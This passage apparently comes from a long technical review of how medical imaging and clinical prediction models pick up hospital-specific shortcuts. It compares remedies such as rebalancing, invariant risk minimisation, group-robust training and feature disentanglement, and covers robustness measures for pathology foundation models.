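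$$p(y\mid r(x),h)=p(y\mid r(x))$$

They prove that a model that meets this condition predicts at least as well as one that uses only the prevalence, however strongly the hospital correlates with the disease in the test data. They measure performance by the model's predicted probabilities, not its accuracy at a cut-off, and they assume that a sick patient's film from a given hospital always looks the same on average.

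Compton and colleagues found some support for this in their results. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The hospital was also harder to predict from the features of networks trained to detect atelectasis (93% accuracy) than from those of the other networks (99%). This is weak evidence because it rests on one disease and a gap of six percentage points, and the loss of training X-rays may matter more in practice. Reweighting, which counts some patients more heavily instead of discarding others, would avoid that loss, but Compton and colleagues did not test it.

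### Choosing which hospital to add

Developers may also be able to avoid harm by choosing the second hospital carefully. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this choice by training models to predict which patients would die, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. Each hospital supplied 1,500 stays for training and 400 for testing. They tested each model only at the hospital whose training data they wanted to supplement, and measured AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off.

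Adding one hospital's data could improve a model's performance at a second hospital but reduce it at a third. With a simple regression model, adding hospital 443's records raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. More data can therefore make a model worse at ranking patients, not just at classifying them with a fixed cut-off, though a drop of 0.01 is small.

To predict which hospitals' data would help, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a candidate hospital's patients from those of the hospital that needed more data. They then averaged the classifier's estimates of the probability that each of the candidate's patients came from the candidate. An average near 0.5 means the two hospitals' patients have similar records, and an average near 1 means they are easy to tell apart.

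The higher this score, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to do at the other. The correlation was only −0.30, so the score accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance. Comparing the hospitals by their patients' age, sex, race or death rates predicted performance no better, and none of those correlations was significant. The score can be calculated from a small sample, since 100 patients gave almost the same ranking of hospital pairs as 2,000.

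The researchers tried the score on two hospitals. These are the results for hospital 199 with the regression model:

| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

The order is as hoped, but the differences are small. A neural network was less sensitive to the choice of hospitals, and at hospital 443 even adding the three least similar hospitals improved its performance slightly. Worst-group accuracy, measured across racial groups, was erratic, probably because some groups were very small. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised it from 0.58 to 0.83 at hospital 443 but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.50 at hospital 199.

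The score may be of little use for X-rays. Compton and colleagues could tell their four collections apart almost perfectly, so a good classifier would give every pair a score close to 1, and the scores wouldn't show which hospital to choose.

### At a third hospital

Compton and colleagues tested their networks only at hospitals that could supply training data. In the worked example, pooling data from A and B removes the drop in accuracy between them but doesn't help at hospital C. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed, 2026), a study of eye photographs, suggests that this can happen with real data. The researchers trained five kinds of network on one or two of three public datasets and tested them on a dataset left out of training. The average AUC on that dataset was 0.702 after training on one source and 0.695 after training on two, compared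 with 0.913 on new images from the training source.

The share of glaucoma cases ranges from 26% to 56% across the three datasets, so pooling them creates a correlation between diagnosis and source, but Rahman and colleagues did not test whether the networks used it. The datasets are also small, with 485 to 705 photographs each. Adjusting the cut-off isn't always enough. When the researchers reset the cut-offs of the single-source networks using a tenth of the new dataset's images, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients rose only from 0.616 to 0.639.

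*Deep Learning-based Assessment* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, reached a more favourable conclusion about pooling. Networks trained at a single site did well at that site and failed elsewhere, while a network trained on all the sites did best on a pooled test set. This supports the usual advice, but if prevalence differs between sites, a network can also improve its score on a pooled test set by recognising the site.

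A second hospital's films can be useful even without their diagnoses. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) first trained a network on unlabelled films from two sources, then froze it and trained only a final layer to recognise pneumonia, using labels from one source. This raised the AUC at a third source by about 0.095. The first stage uses no diagnoses, so it can't teach the network that pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at the other. But the third source was not always entirely new, because one of the three collections, the Radiological Society of North America's, consists of films taken from the NIH collection.

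## Algorithms designed to filter out spurious correlations, tested across hospitals

Undersampling weakens a spurious correlation by changing the training data. Other methods instead change the objective that the algorithm minimises. Most of them use information that ordinary training does not, such as which hospital each case came from.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that when developers shuffle data from several sources together, they lose information about how correlations vary between sources. They imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture behind the cow in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other. If developers shuffle the pictures, they can see only that green goes with cows. If they keep the two sets separate, they can also see that the strength of the link varies, which is a reason to distrust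 it.

### Features that work the same way at every hospital

Invariant risk minimisation, the method Arjovsky and colleagues propose, splits a model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the image into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The method looks for features for which a single classifier is the best possible one at every hospital. If $R^h$ is the average error at hospital $h$, the problem is

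$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{h} R^{h}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\,R^{h}(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } h$$

Without the condition, this is ordinary training with every hospital counted equally. The condition excludes any set of features for which a different classifier would do better at one of the hospitals. For the usual error measures, this means patients with the same features must be equally likely to be sick at every hospital where those features occur.

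The problem is hard to solve because each condition contains a minimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They let $\Phi$ stand for the whole model, multiply its output by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and measure how the error at each hospital would change if $w$ moved slightly:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{h}\Big[R^{h}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^{h}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^{2}\Big]$$

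If the output is the log-odds of disease, a larger $w$ makes the model more confident and a smaller $w$ makes it less confident. The penalty is zero when neither change would reduce the error at any hospital. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose hospital A's bedside machine images 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, as in the worked example, but hospital B's images 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. An ordinary model trained on both hospitals that uses only the mark gives every patient with a mark a 73% probability of disease. The correct figure is 86% at A and 61% at B. The gradient is −0.13 at A, where the model should be more confident, and +0.13 at B, where it should be less confident. These gradients cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training corrects neither error. The penalty squares each gradient before adding them, so they no longer cancel.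 A model that uses only the lung sign has a gradient of zero at both hospitals and incurs no penalty.

### Two marks of equal strength

In the original worked example, A's text tag and B's inverted greyscale are equally strong. The tag alone fails the condition, because a patient without a tag has a 7% chance of being sick at A and a 40% chance at B. But a network can learn the feature "any bedside mark", meaning either a tag or an inverted greyscale. At both hospitals, 86% of patients with this feature are sick, compared with 7% of those without it.

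The feature therefore passes, and invariant risk minimisation keeps it because it predicts the disease better than the lung sign does. The method ends up with the same rule that ordinary training learns from the pooled films, so it also fails at hospital C.

The method can help only if the training hospitals differ in how strongly the mark correlates with the disease. Adding a hospital whose mark looks different but correlates just as strongly does not push the algorithm to ignore the marks.

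Invariant risk minimization requires a sign to imply the same probability of disease at every hospital, and even a real sign of disease fails this condition if prevalence differs. If 40% of patients were sick at hospital A and 10% at hospital B, a lung sign could still appear in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy at both. But among patients with the sign, 73% would be sick at A and 31% at B. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, note that the best classifier can be the same everywhere only if prevalence is. Pneumonia rates in the public X-ray collections differ by a factor of more than five, so developers would have to equalise them before using the method.

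### How many hospitals the method needs

Rosenfeld and colleagues also worked out how many hospitals would be enough. In their model, each patient's data includes some features whose relation to the disease is the same at every hospital and $d_e$ features whose relation to it varies between hospitals. They assume unlimited patients from each of $E$ hospitals, so none of the failures they find comes from a shortage of patients.

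If the features combine linearly, the method finds the right model when $E>d_e$, except in unlikely coincidences. With fewer hospitals, its solution relies on hospital features. A model that uses only hospital features can even have a lower error on the training hospitals than the best model that uses only the disease.

An example with two hospitals and two signals shows why. Suppose blur is twice as strongly related to disease at hospital A as at hospital B, and the reverse is true of contrast. Each signal alone fails the condition. But if both are equally noisy, their sum is equally informative at both hospitals, so it passes. Adding a third hospital would usually make the sum fail, but adding a third signal would make a new passing combination possible. By this count, a dozen hospital signals would require 13 hospitals.

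The result is worse for non-linear models, such as neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model can come very close to the method's optimum and agree with the disease-only model on nearly all training patients, yet predict like an ordinarily trained model at a hospital that differs enough from the training hospitals. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a model.

The method can also fail on small problems with a known answer. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues devised six such problems, all linear, in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021). None of the three recent algorithms they tested, including invariant risk minimisation, solved all six.

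### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training replaces the average error with the error of whichever group the model currently handles worst:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $g$ is a group of patients and $n_g$ is its size. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the usual version of the algorithm, which keeps a weight for every group. At each step it measures each group's error, raises the weights of groups with larger errors, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted sum of the errors. Small groups get some extra weight because models usually do worse on new patients from them.

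A large network can memorise the few patients in a small group, reducing its training error on that group to zero while still using the shortcut for everyone else. Developers therefore have to limit memorisation by penalising large weights and stopping training early.

Whether these algorithms help depends on how developers group the patients. If they divide A's patients by diagnosis and tag, the rule that follows the tag is wrong about all 40 sick patients without a tag and all 60 healthy patients with one. The lung rule is right about 80% of every group, so training for the worst group selects the lung rule. But if they divide the pooled patients by diagnosis and hospital, the rule that follows either mark is right about 90% of every group. The lung rule is still right about only 80%, so the algorithm continues to rely on the marks.

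Hospital labels are therefore not enough here, because someone has to notice the mark and record it for every film. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the error at the hospital where the model performs worst amounts to ordinary training with some hospitals weighted more than others. If a mark is useful at every hospital, changing the weights won't make it less useful.

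### Separating the disease from the hospital

A third family of methods tries to keep the shortcut out of the features that the diagnosis depends on. Müller and Berens compared several designs. In adversarial training, one classifier predicts the disease from the network's features and another predicts the shortcut, such as the hospital or the patient's sex. The network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{shortcut}}$$

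Because of the minus sign, the network changes its features to make the second classifier fail. That classifier keeps learning at the same time, so the network can succeed only by removing the information.

Other designs split the features into two parts, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the shortcut, and penalise any dependence $D$ between them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{shortcut}}\big)+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

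One choice for $D$ is mutual information, which is zero only if neither part gives any information about the other. An additional network has to estimate it and keep learning as the features change. Distance correlation is faster to calculate. It measures whether images that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$.

Adversarial training also fails on the worked example when the hospital is treated as the shortcut. A bedside mark appears on 42% of the films at each hospital, so "any bedside mark" is useless for guessing the hospital, and training does not push the network to remove it. The network only has to stop distinguishing a tag from an inverted greyscale. A further problem arises if prevalence differs between the hospitals, because the disease itself then helps to identify the hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that force features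 to have the same distribution everywhere.

Developers can name the mark as the shortcut instead. But the mark and the disease occur together in the training data, so features that perfectly capture one can't be independent of features that perfectly capture the other. Balancing the data first removes this conflict.

The requirements differ as follows:

| Method | Developers must know, for each training case | Training hospitals |
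|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | Diagnosis and hospital | Several, with equal prevalence and correlations of different strength |
| Group-robust training | Diagnosis and mark | One is enough if every combination of mark and diagnosis occurs |
| Adversarial training, mutual information | Diagnosis and mark | One is enough if the mark and the diagnosis don't coincide completely |

### Intensive-care records and X-rays in 2021

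Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared ordinary training with seven alternatives on medical data. These included invariant risk minimisation, two related methods that penalise differences in error between hospitals, and CORAL, which matches the averages and correlations of features across hospitals. Group-robust training used the data sources as its groups, rather than marks.

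The researchers first predicted which of 30,680 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using records from the first 48 hours. They grouped the hospitals by US region, trained on the Midwest, West and Northeast, and tested on the South. For chest X-rays, they trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and tested on PadChest. One network predicted eight findings together and another only pneumonia. For each algorithm, they tried ten random settings, kept the best model, and repeated the whole procedure five times. These are the average AUCs when they chose the best model using patients from the training sources:

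| Task | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Group-robust training | CORAL | Trained at the test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| Eight X-ray findings | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.855 | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.841 |

The first row can't show whether the algorithms work. A model trained on the South did no better there than one trained on the other regions, so there was no drop in performance for the algorithms to prevent. Performance did drop on the X-rays, but only CORAL's pneumonia score suggests a gain from using an algorithm. Even that gain is uncertain because scores from ordinary training varied between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.053.

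The X-ray test also didn't meet the conditions for invariant risk minimisation, because it had only two training hospitals, with pneumonia rates of 7.4% and 2.5%. A poor result was therefore to be expected, but it is still informative for developers, who often have similar data.

To create a drop in performance on the intensive-care data, Zhang and colleagues added a false clue to each record, a copy of the outcome that was flipped in some records. The copy was wrong in 0%, 10% and 20% of records in the three training regions, and in 90% in the South, the test region. The correlation therefore varied in strength during training, as invariant risk minimisation requires, and reversed in the test. Models had an AUC of 0.31 with ordinary training and 0.35 with invariant risk minimisation. The best of the alternatives reached 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A model that ignored the clue could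 have scored 0.88.

In another experiment, the researchers shifted patients' recorded weight by an amount that depended on the outcome. When they made the shift vary more between regions, the AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.56 for both ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation.

### Choosing among the trained models

Developers usually train many models with different settings and keep the one that scores best on validation data, which come from patients set aside for this purpose. If the validation data contain the shortcut, this favours models that use it. At hospital A, a developer choosing between a model that relies on the tag and scores 90% and one that relies on the lung and scores 80% would discard the second, even though it is the better model. An algorithm can therefore produce a good model in training and still fail in practice because the developer discards that model.

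Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by choosing the models a second time. For the intensive-care data, they used a separate set of hospitals with no recorded region, where half of the false copies were wrong. The clue was therefore worthless there, as in a balanced test set. These are the AUCs in the South:

| Algorithm | Chosen on the training regions | Chosen on separate hospitals |
|---|---|---|
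| Ordinary training | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| Group-robust training | 0.317 | 0.677 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.347 | 0.733 |

Using separate hospitals to choose the model raised the AUC of ordinary training by 0.37, while changing the algorithm but keeping the old selection method raised it by at most 0.10. Some of the ten settings presumably produced models that relied less on the spurious clue, and the separate hospitals helped to identify those models.

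This is a favourable case, because the researchers designed the separate hospitals to lie between the training regions and the South. On the unaltered X-rays, selecting models on a separate collection (NIH's) slightly lowered the pneumonia AUC of ordinary training, from 0.718 to 0.697. A developer using this method also has to find a separate hospital, and then can't count it as an external test.

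Model selection also explains some of the early optimism about these algorithms. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that used coloured handwritten digits, a popular test in which colour is the shortcut. Most of the algorithms' gains over ordinary training disappeared when researchers could no longer use the test data to choose the model.

### Benchmarks with known shortcuts

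More recent studies have mostly focused on known shortcuts. The 2026 benchmark by Müller and Berens includes the experiment on fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. It also includes retinal scans, some showing drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. The researchers applied a filter that imitates scanner noise and matched it to the diagnosis in 95% of the training scans. The table gives AUCs on balanced and reversed test sets. Rebalancing means repeating the rare combinations during training.

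| Method | Fluid, balanced | Fluid, reversed | Drusen, balanced | Drusen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

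These methods improve on ordinary training by much more than the 2021 methods did. Their tests are also easier in one respect, because the algorithm receives a label for the shortcut with every training image. On the chest X-rays, no method clearly beat rebalancing, which uses the same labels and needs no new objective. On the retinal scans, separating the features seemed to improve somewhat on rebalancing, although the score for rebalancing varied a lot between training runs.

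Müller and Berens also checked whether the disease features still contained the shortcut. A simple classifier could guess a patient's sex from them with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 52% after training with mutual information. Rebalancing and mutual information had almost the same AUC on the reversed set, so the leftover information about sex evidently did little harm there. Training on the X-rays took 52 minutes with mutual information and two minutes with rebalancing, so removing all of that information may not be worth the extra time.

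Hospital data usually contain more than one shortcut. MIMM-X, the method by Fay and colleagues, gives the diagnosis one block of features and each suspected shortcut another, then minimises the mutual information between the diagnosis block and all the others together. It also adjusts how much each prediction task counts during training, so that shortcuts that are easy to learn don't crowd out the diagnosis. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to detect fluid in chest X-rays, with both sex and age matching the diagnosis in 90% of cases. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

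| Method | Same correlations as in training | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.6 | 64.0 | 42.6 |
| Distance correlation | 87.8 | 69.0 | 42.2 |
| Mutual information, one shortcut at a time | 87.2 | 71.4 | 51.0 |
| Rebalancing | 77.7 | 76.4 | 70.3 |
| MIMM-X | 86.3 | 76.5 | 70.4 |

Judged by the first column alone, distance correlation would be the best choice, but it has the lowest score in the last column. For the third row, the researchers trained a separate model for each shortcut and averaged the results. Addressing only sex or only age achieved little.

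MIMM-X and rebalancing perform equally well on the balanced and reversed sets. But when the correlations reverse, MIMM-X loses 16 points and rebalancing loses 7, so neither method avoids the shortcuts completely.

In Fay and colleagues' experiment with brain scans, one of the two shortcuts was the study that had supplied the scan, which is closer to a hospital signal than sex or age. Rebalancing scored 91.8% on the test set with the same correlations as the training data, 87.3% on the balanced set and 81.9% on the set with the correlations reversed. MIMM-X scored higher only on the reversed set, by less than one point, and scored almost five points lower on the balanced set. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing more than tripled the size of the training set, which makes training slower.

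### One pair of hospitals, two arrangements

Delzer and Bender used the hospital as the shortcut. They trained a network to recognise breast cancer that had spread, using microscope images of tissue from two hospitals. One hospital's images have a pink cast and the other's are more purple. In the first arrangement, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. In the second, the healthy images came equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the cancerous ones came from one hospital.

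Each training set had only 800 images, with eight in each rare combination of hospital and diagnosis. In the first arrangement, ordinary training scored 99% on validation data with the same correlation and 55% on a balanced test set of 6,800 images. The researchers then tried to repair the trained network in five ways:

- They retrained its last layer on 32 images, eight from each combination of hospital and diagnosis.
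- They continued training with the group-robust objective.
- They found the direction in the network's features that separates the hospitals and removed it.
- They left that direction in place but penalised the network for reacting to it.
- They used an image generator to edit training images until the network changed its diagnosis. A second network, standing in for a human expert, judged whether the tissue had really changed. If it hadn't, the edited image went into the training set with its original diagnosis.

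The table gives average accuracy across the four combinations, with worst-group accuracy in brackets, in per cent:

| Repair | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 (9.2) | 75.4 (42.1) |
| Retrained last layer | 63.2 (23.0) | 81.8 (60.5) |
| Group-robust training | 72.6 (53.9) | 81.0 (75.6) |
| Hospital direction removed | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.5 (65.3) |
| Reaction to the hospital penalised | 81.3 (68.7) | 75.1 (54.9) |
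| Edited images | 78.7 (45.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |

The penalty had the highest average in the first arrangement and the lowest in the second, where it was slightly below no repair. Retraining the last layer gave the smallest gain in the first arrangement and the largest in the second. The two arrangements used the same hospitals, colours and disease, and differed only in their mix of images. A developer who chose a repair by testing on one arrangement would have chosen badly for the other.

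Some of this reshuffling may be due to chance. Delzer and Bender chose most of the repaired models by their average accuracy on a validation set that contained just two images from each rare combination, so a single image could change the average by 12.5 points. They consider this kind of selection unreliable and a serious obstacle to using such methods in practice.

Editing images did best in most of the study's nine comparisons, which also covered faces, simple shapes and ovarian tissue. This method needs no labels for the shortcut, but the study judged the edits with a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods didn't have. Without that network, a human expert would have to judge thousands of edited images. The test images came from the same two hospitals as the training images, so the experiment shows how well a repair removes a known shortcut but not how the model would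 do at a third hospital.

### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

Most hospital data has no labels for the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them automatically by grouping the network's heatmaps, hoping that images diagnosed by colour would form one cluster and images diagnosed by tissue another. This produced usable labels in the second arrangement but not the first. With those labels, retraining the last layer, group-robust training and removing the hospital direction scored 76.5% to 77.5%, barely above the unrepaired network's 75.4%.

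A few labels from an expert may work better. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) had someone mark a small number of images as having or lacking the shortcut. They passed these images through a network already trained on medical images, averaged the features of each group, and gave every other image the label of the group whose average was closer to its own features. One of their tests used CheXpert X-rays of collapsed lungs, with medical devices such as tubes as the shortcut.

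A simple classifier on top of the same network had a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%. Giving more weight to rare combinations of diagnosis and estimated label raised this to 71.0%. The researchers' own method, which also makes the features of films that differ only in the shortcut more similar, reached 73.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the estimated labels and the reweighting. On photographs of skin, where the shortcut was a ruler, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 58.6% but lowered average accuracy from 98.2% to 74.8%.

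Reweighting still depends on having a few real patients in the rare groups. For text, a language model can write the missing cases. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) did this with clinical notes in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, where the shortcut was the caregiver's writing style. If one doctor sees mostly very ill patients, her abbreviations become a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers generated notes as other caregivers might have written them, kept the original diagnoses, and added the new notes to the training data. When the test data differed from the training data, the resulting models were more accurate than those trained with the standard methods in the comparison.

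This approach needs a record of who wrote each note, and it has the same weakness as editing a chest drain out of an X-ray. If one doctor's notes mostly describe very ill patients, a language model trained on them may add symptoms when it imitates her style. Someone would have to compare a sample of the rewritten notes with the originals to check that only the style had changed.

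## Tissue slides and the large models trained on them

To diagnose most cancers, a pathologist looks at a thin slice of the tumour under a microscope. Laboratory staff either freeze the tissue or preserve it in formalin and embed it in wax. They then cut it and stain it with hematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours the rest pink. A scanner then makes a digital image of the glass slide.

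Each of these steps can leave traces of the hospital a slide came from. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) note that freezing and formalin produce different artefacts, that colours depend on the stain's recipe and how long the tissue sits in it, and that scanners differ in calibration and resolution. A laboratory tends to treat all its patients' tissue the same way, so its slides look alike, as with the pink or purple cast in Delzer and Bender's images.

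### Recognising hospitals in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Much of the early work on tissue slides used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with slides from more than 140 institutions. Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify which institution had submitted a slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients probably explain little of the slide-based networks' performance.

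The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts a slide's colours so that slides from different laboratories look more alike. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, and the networks still identified the institution with an average AUC above 0.85 after each one. Normalisation reduced some colour differences but had little effect on texture, which is how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels. Normalising texture as well might make the hospital harder to identify, but texture also contains information about the tumour.

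Normalisation does not fully remove even differences in staining. In a simulation with slides from a single hospital, researchers added an artificial staining fault to 23 of 69 slides, and a network distinguished these from the rest perfectly. Its AUC was still 0.934 after greyscale normalisation, the most effective method tested.

Dehkharghanian, Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, tested whether networks learn features that identify a slide's hospital even when they aren't trained to do so. They extracted features from 8,579 TCGA slides from 141 institutions using two networks of the same design, one trained only on everyday photographs and the other trained on TCGA slides to recognise types of cancer. They then used a small classifier to predict the institution from these features. Among the 24 largest contributors, it was right 70% of the time with features from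 the network trained on photographs and 86% with those from the network trained on slides.

They conclude that the second network used hospital patterns to classify cancers. Those patterns could help because 57 of the institutions had supplied only one type of cancer. But a network trained on tissue should also describe tissue in more detail, and that detail could help identify a hospital even if the network never used it to diagnose cancer. The second network was also better at identifying hospitals within each type of cancer, which rules out the simplest alternative, that it inferred the hospital from the type of cancer.

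### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

Howard and colleagues also measured how much the hospital signal inflates test scores. They trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours, such as mutations, ancestry and survival, many of which varied between hospitals. They used threefold cross-validation, splitting the data into three parts and using each part to test a network trained on the other two.

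In standard cross-validation, each hospital's patients can end up in all three parts, so every test is an internal test. *Preserved-site* cross-validation keeps all of a hospital's patients in the same part, so every test uses hospitals that supplied no training data. An optimisation program groups the hospitals so that the feature is about equally common in each part.

Keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict in the standard test, 20 were no longer detectable. These are some of the larger drops:

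| Prediction | AUC, standard split | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| RNF43 mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| No progression within three years, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

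The scores below 0.5 may be due to chance, because some of these alterations are rare. Predictions of features that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade, mostly remained accurate. Predictions of two less obvious features in colorectal cancer, BRAF gene mutations and microsatellite instability (a build-up of errors in repetitive DNA), also remained accurate.

Stain normalisation made predictions more reliable across hospitals, although the hospital could still be identified from the slides. With the best method, 17.5% of the predictable features became undetectable when training and test slides came from different hospitals, compared with 36% without normalisation. Howard and colleagues suggest that fainter staining differences make a network more likely to learn from the biology.

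Preserved-site testing can be too strict because it also penalises a real biological link that exists at only one hospital. It can also be too lenient because any feature shared by all TCGA slides still appears on both sides of the split.

### Foundation models and the robustness index

Pathology foundation models learn from far more slides than these networks did (3.1 million for Virchow2, for example). They learn to represent recurring patterns in tissue images without being given diagnoses. A trained model turns each *tile*, a small square cut from a slide, into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Developers can then train a simple classifier on the embeddings for whatever diagnosis they need.

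The training data are highly varied, but the training does not require a model to ignore which hospital a slide came from. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this kind of training rewards a model for representing any recurring structure, including a laboratory's stain.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 TCGA tiles. The tiles covered five types of cancer and five medical centres, in 20 of the 25 possible combinations, with 100 tiles each. To find out whether the cancer or the centre matters more in a model's embeddings, they devised the *robustness index*:

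1. Compute the embedding of every tile.
2. For each tile, find the $k$ other tiles with the most similar embeddings. These are its nearest neighbours, and de Jong and colleagues used 50.
3. Count how many neighbours show the same type of cancer, and how many come from the same centre.
4. Add up both counts over all tiles and divide the first total by the second:

$$R_k=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(y_{ij}=y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(c_{ij}=c_i)}$$

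Here $y_i$ and $c_i$ are the cancer type and centre of tile $i$, and $y_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ are those of its $j$-th neighbour. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a breast cancer tile from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| Neighbour | Number | Same cancer | Same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, hospital A | 4 | yes | yes |
| Breast cancer, hospital B | 2 | yes | no |
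| Colon cancer, hospital A | 3 | no | yes |
| Colon cancer, hospital B | 1 | no | no |

Six neighbours share the tile's cancer and seven share its hospital. If every tile had neighbours like these, the index would be 6/7, or 0.86, and the hospital would matter slightly more than the cancer.

A model with meaningless embeddings would score about 1 on the data that de Jong and colleagues used, because random neighbours share a tile's cancer type as often as its centre. A model that grouped these tiles perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would score about 4, not the infinite score they describe as ideal, because a quarter of each tile's neighbours would still come from the same centre by chance.

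Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%. The comparison is a little unfair, because some tiles may contain too little tissue structure to show the cancer type, while the stain is visible in every tile.

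The errors are better evidence that differences between centres harm classification. De Jong and colleagues classified each tile by its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. This analysis covered only breast and colon cancer, for which they had tiles from all five centres. If the centre had no effect, about a fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

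### PathoROB

Neighbours that share both the cancer and the hospital count on both sides of the original index, which pulls it towards 1. A later version leaves them out, along with neighbours that share neither:

$$\text{RI}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

$SO$ is the number of neighbours from another centre with the same biology, and $OS$ is the number from the same centre with different biology. In the example, $SO$ is 2 and $OS$ is 3, so the index is 0.40 instead of 0.86. The new scale runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two kinds of neighbour are equally common. Scores on the two scales are not comparable. Virchow2 scored 1.2 on the old scale and scores about 0.86 on the new one.

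This version is part of PathoROB, a public benchmark introduced in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark covers 28 biological classes, such as types of tissue and cancer, from 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), a study of prostate biopsies, cites PathoROB results for 20 foundation models, with scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69). Even stain normalisation combined with a statistical correction of the embeddings didn't eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

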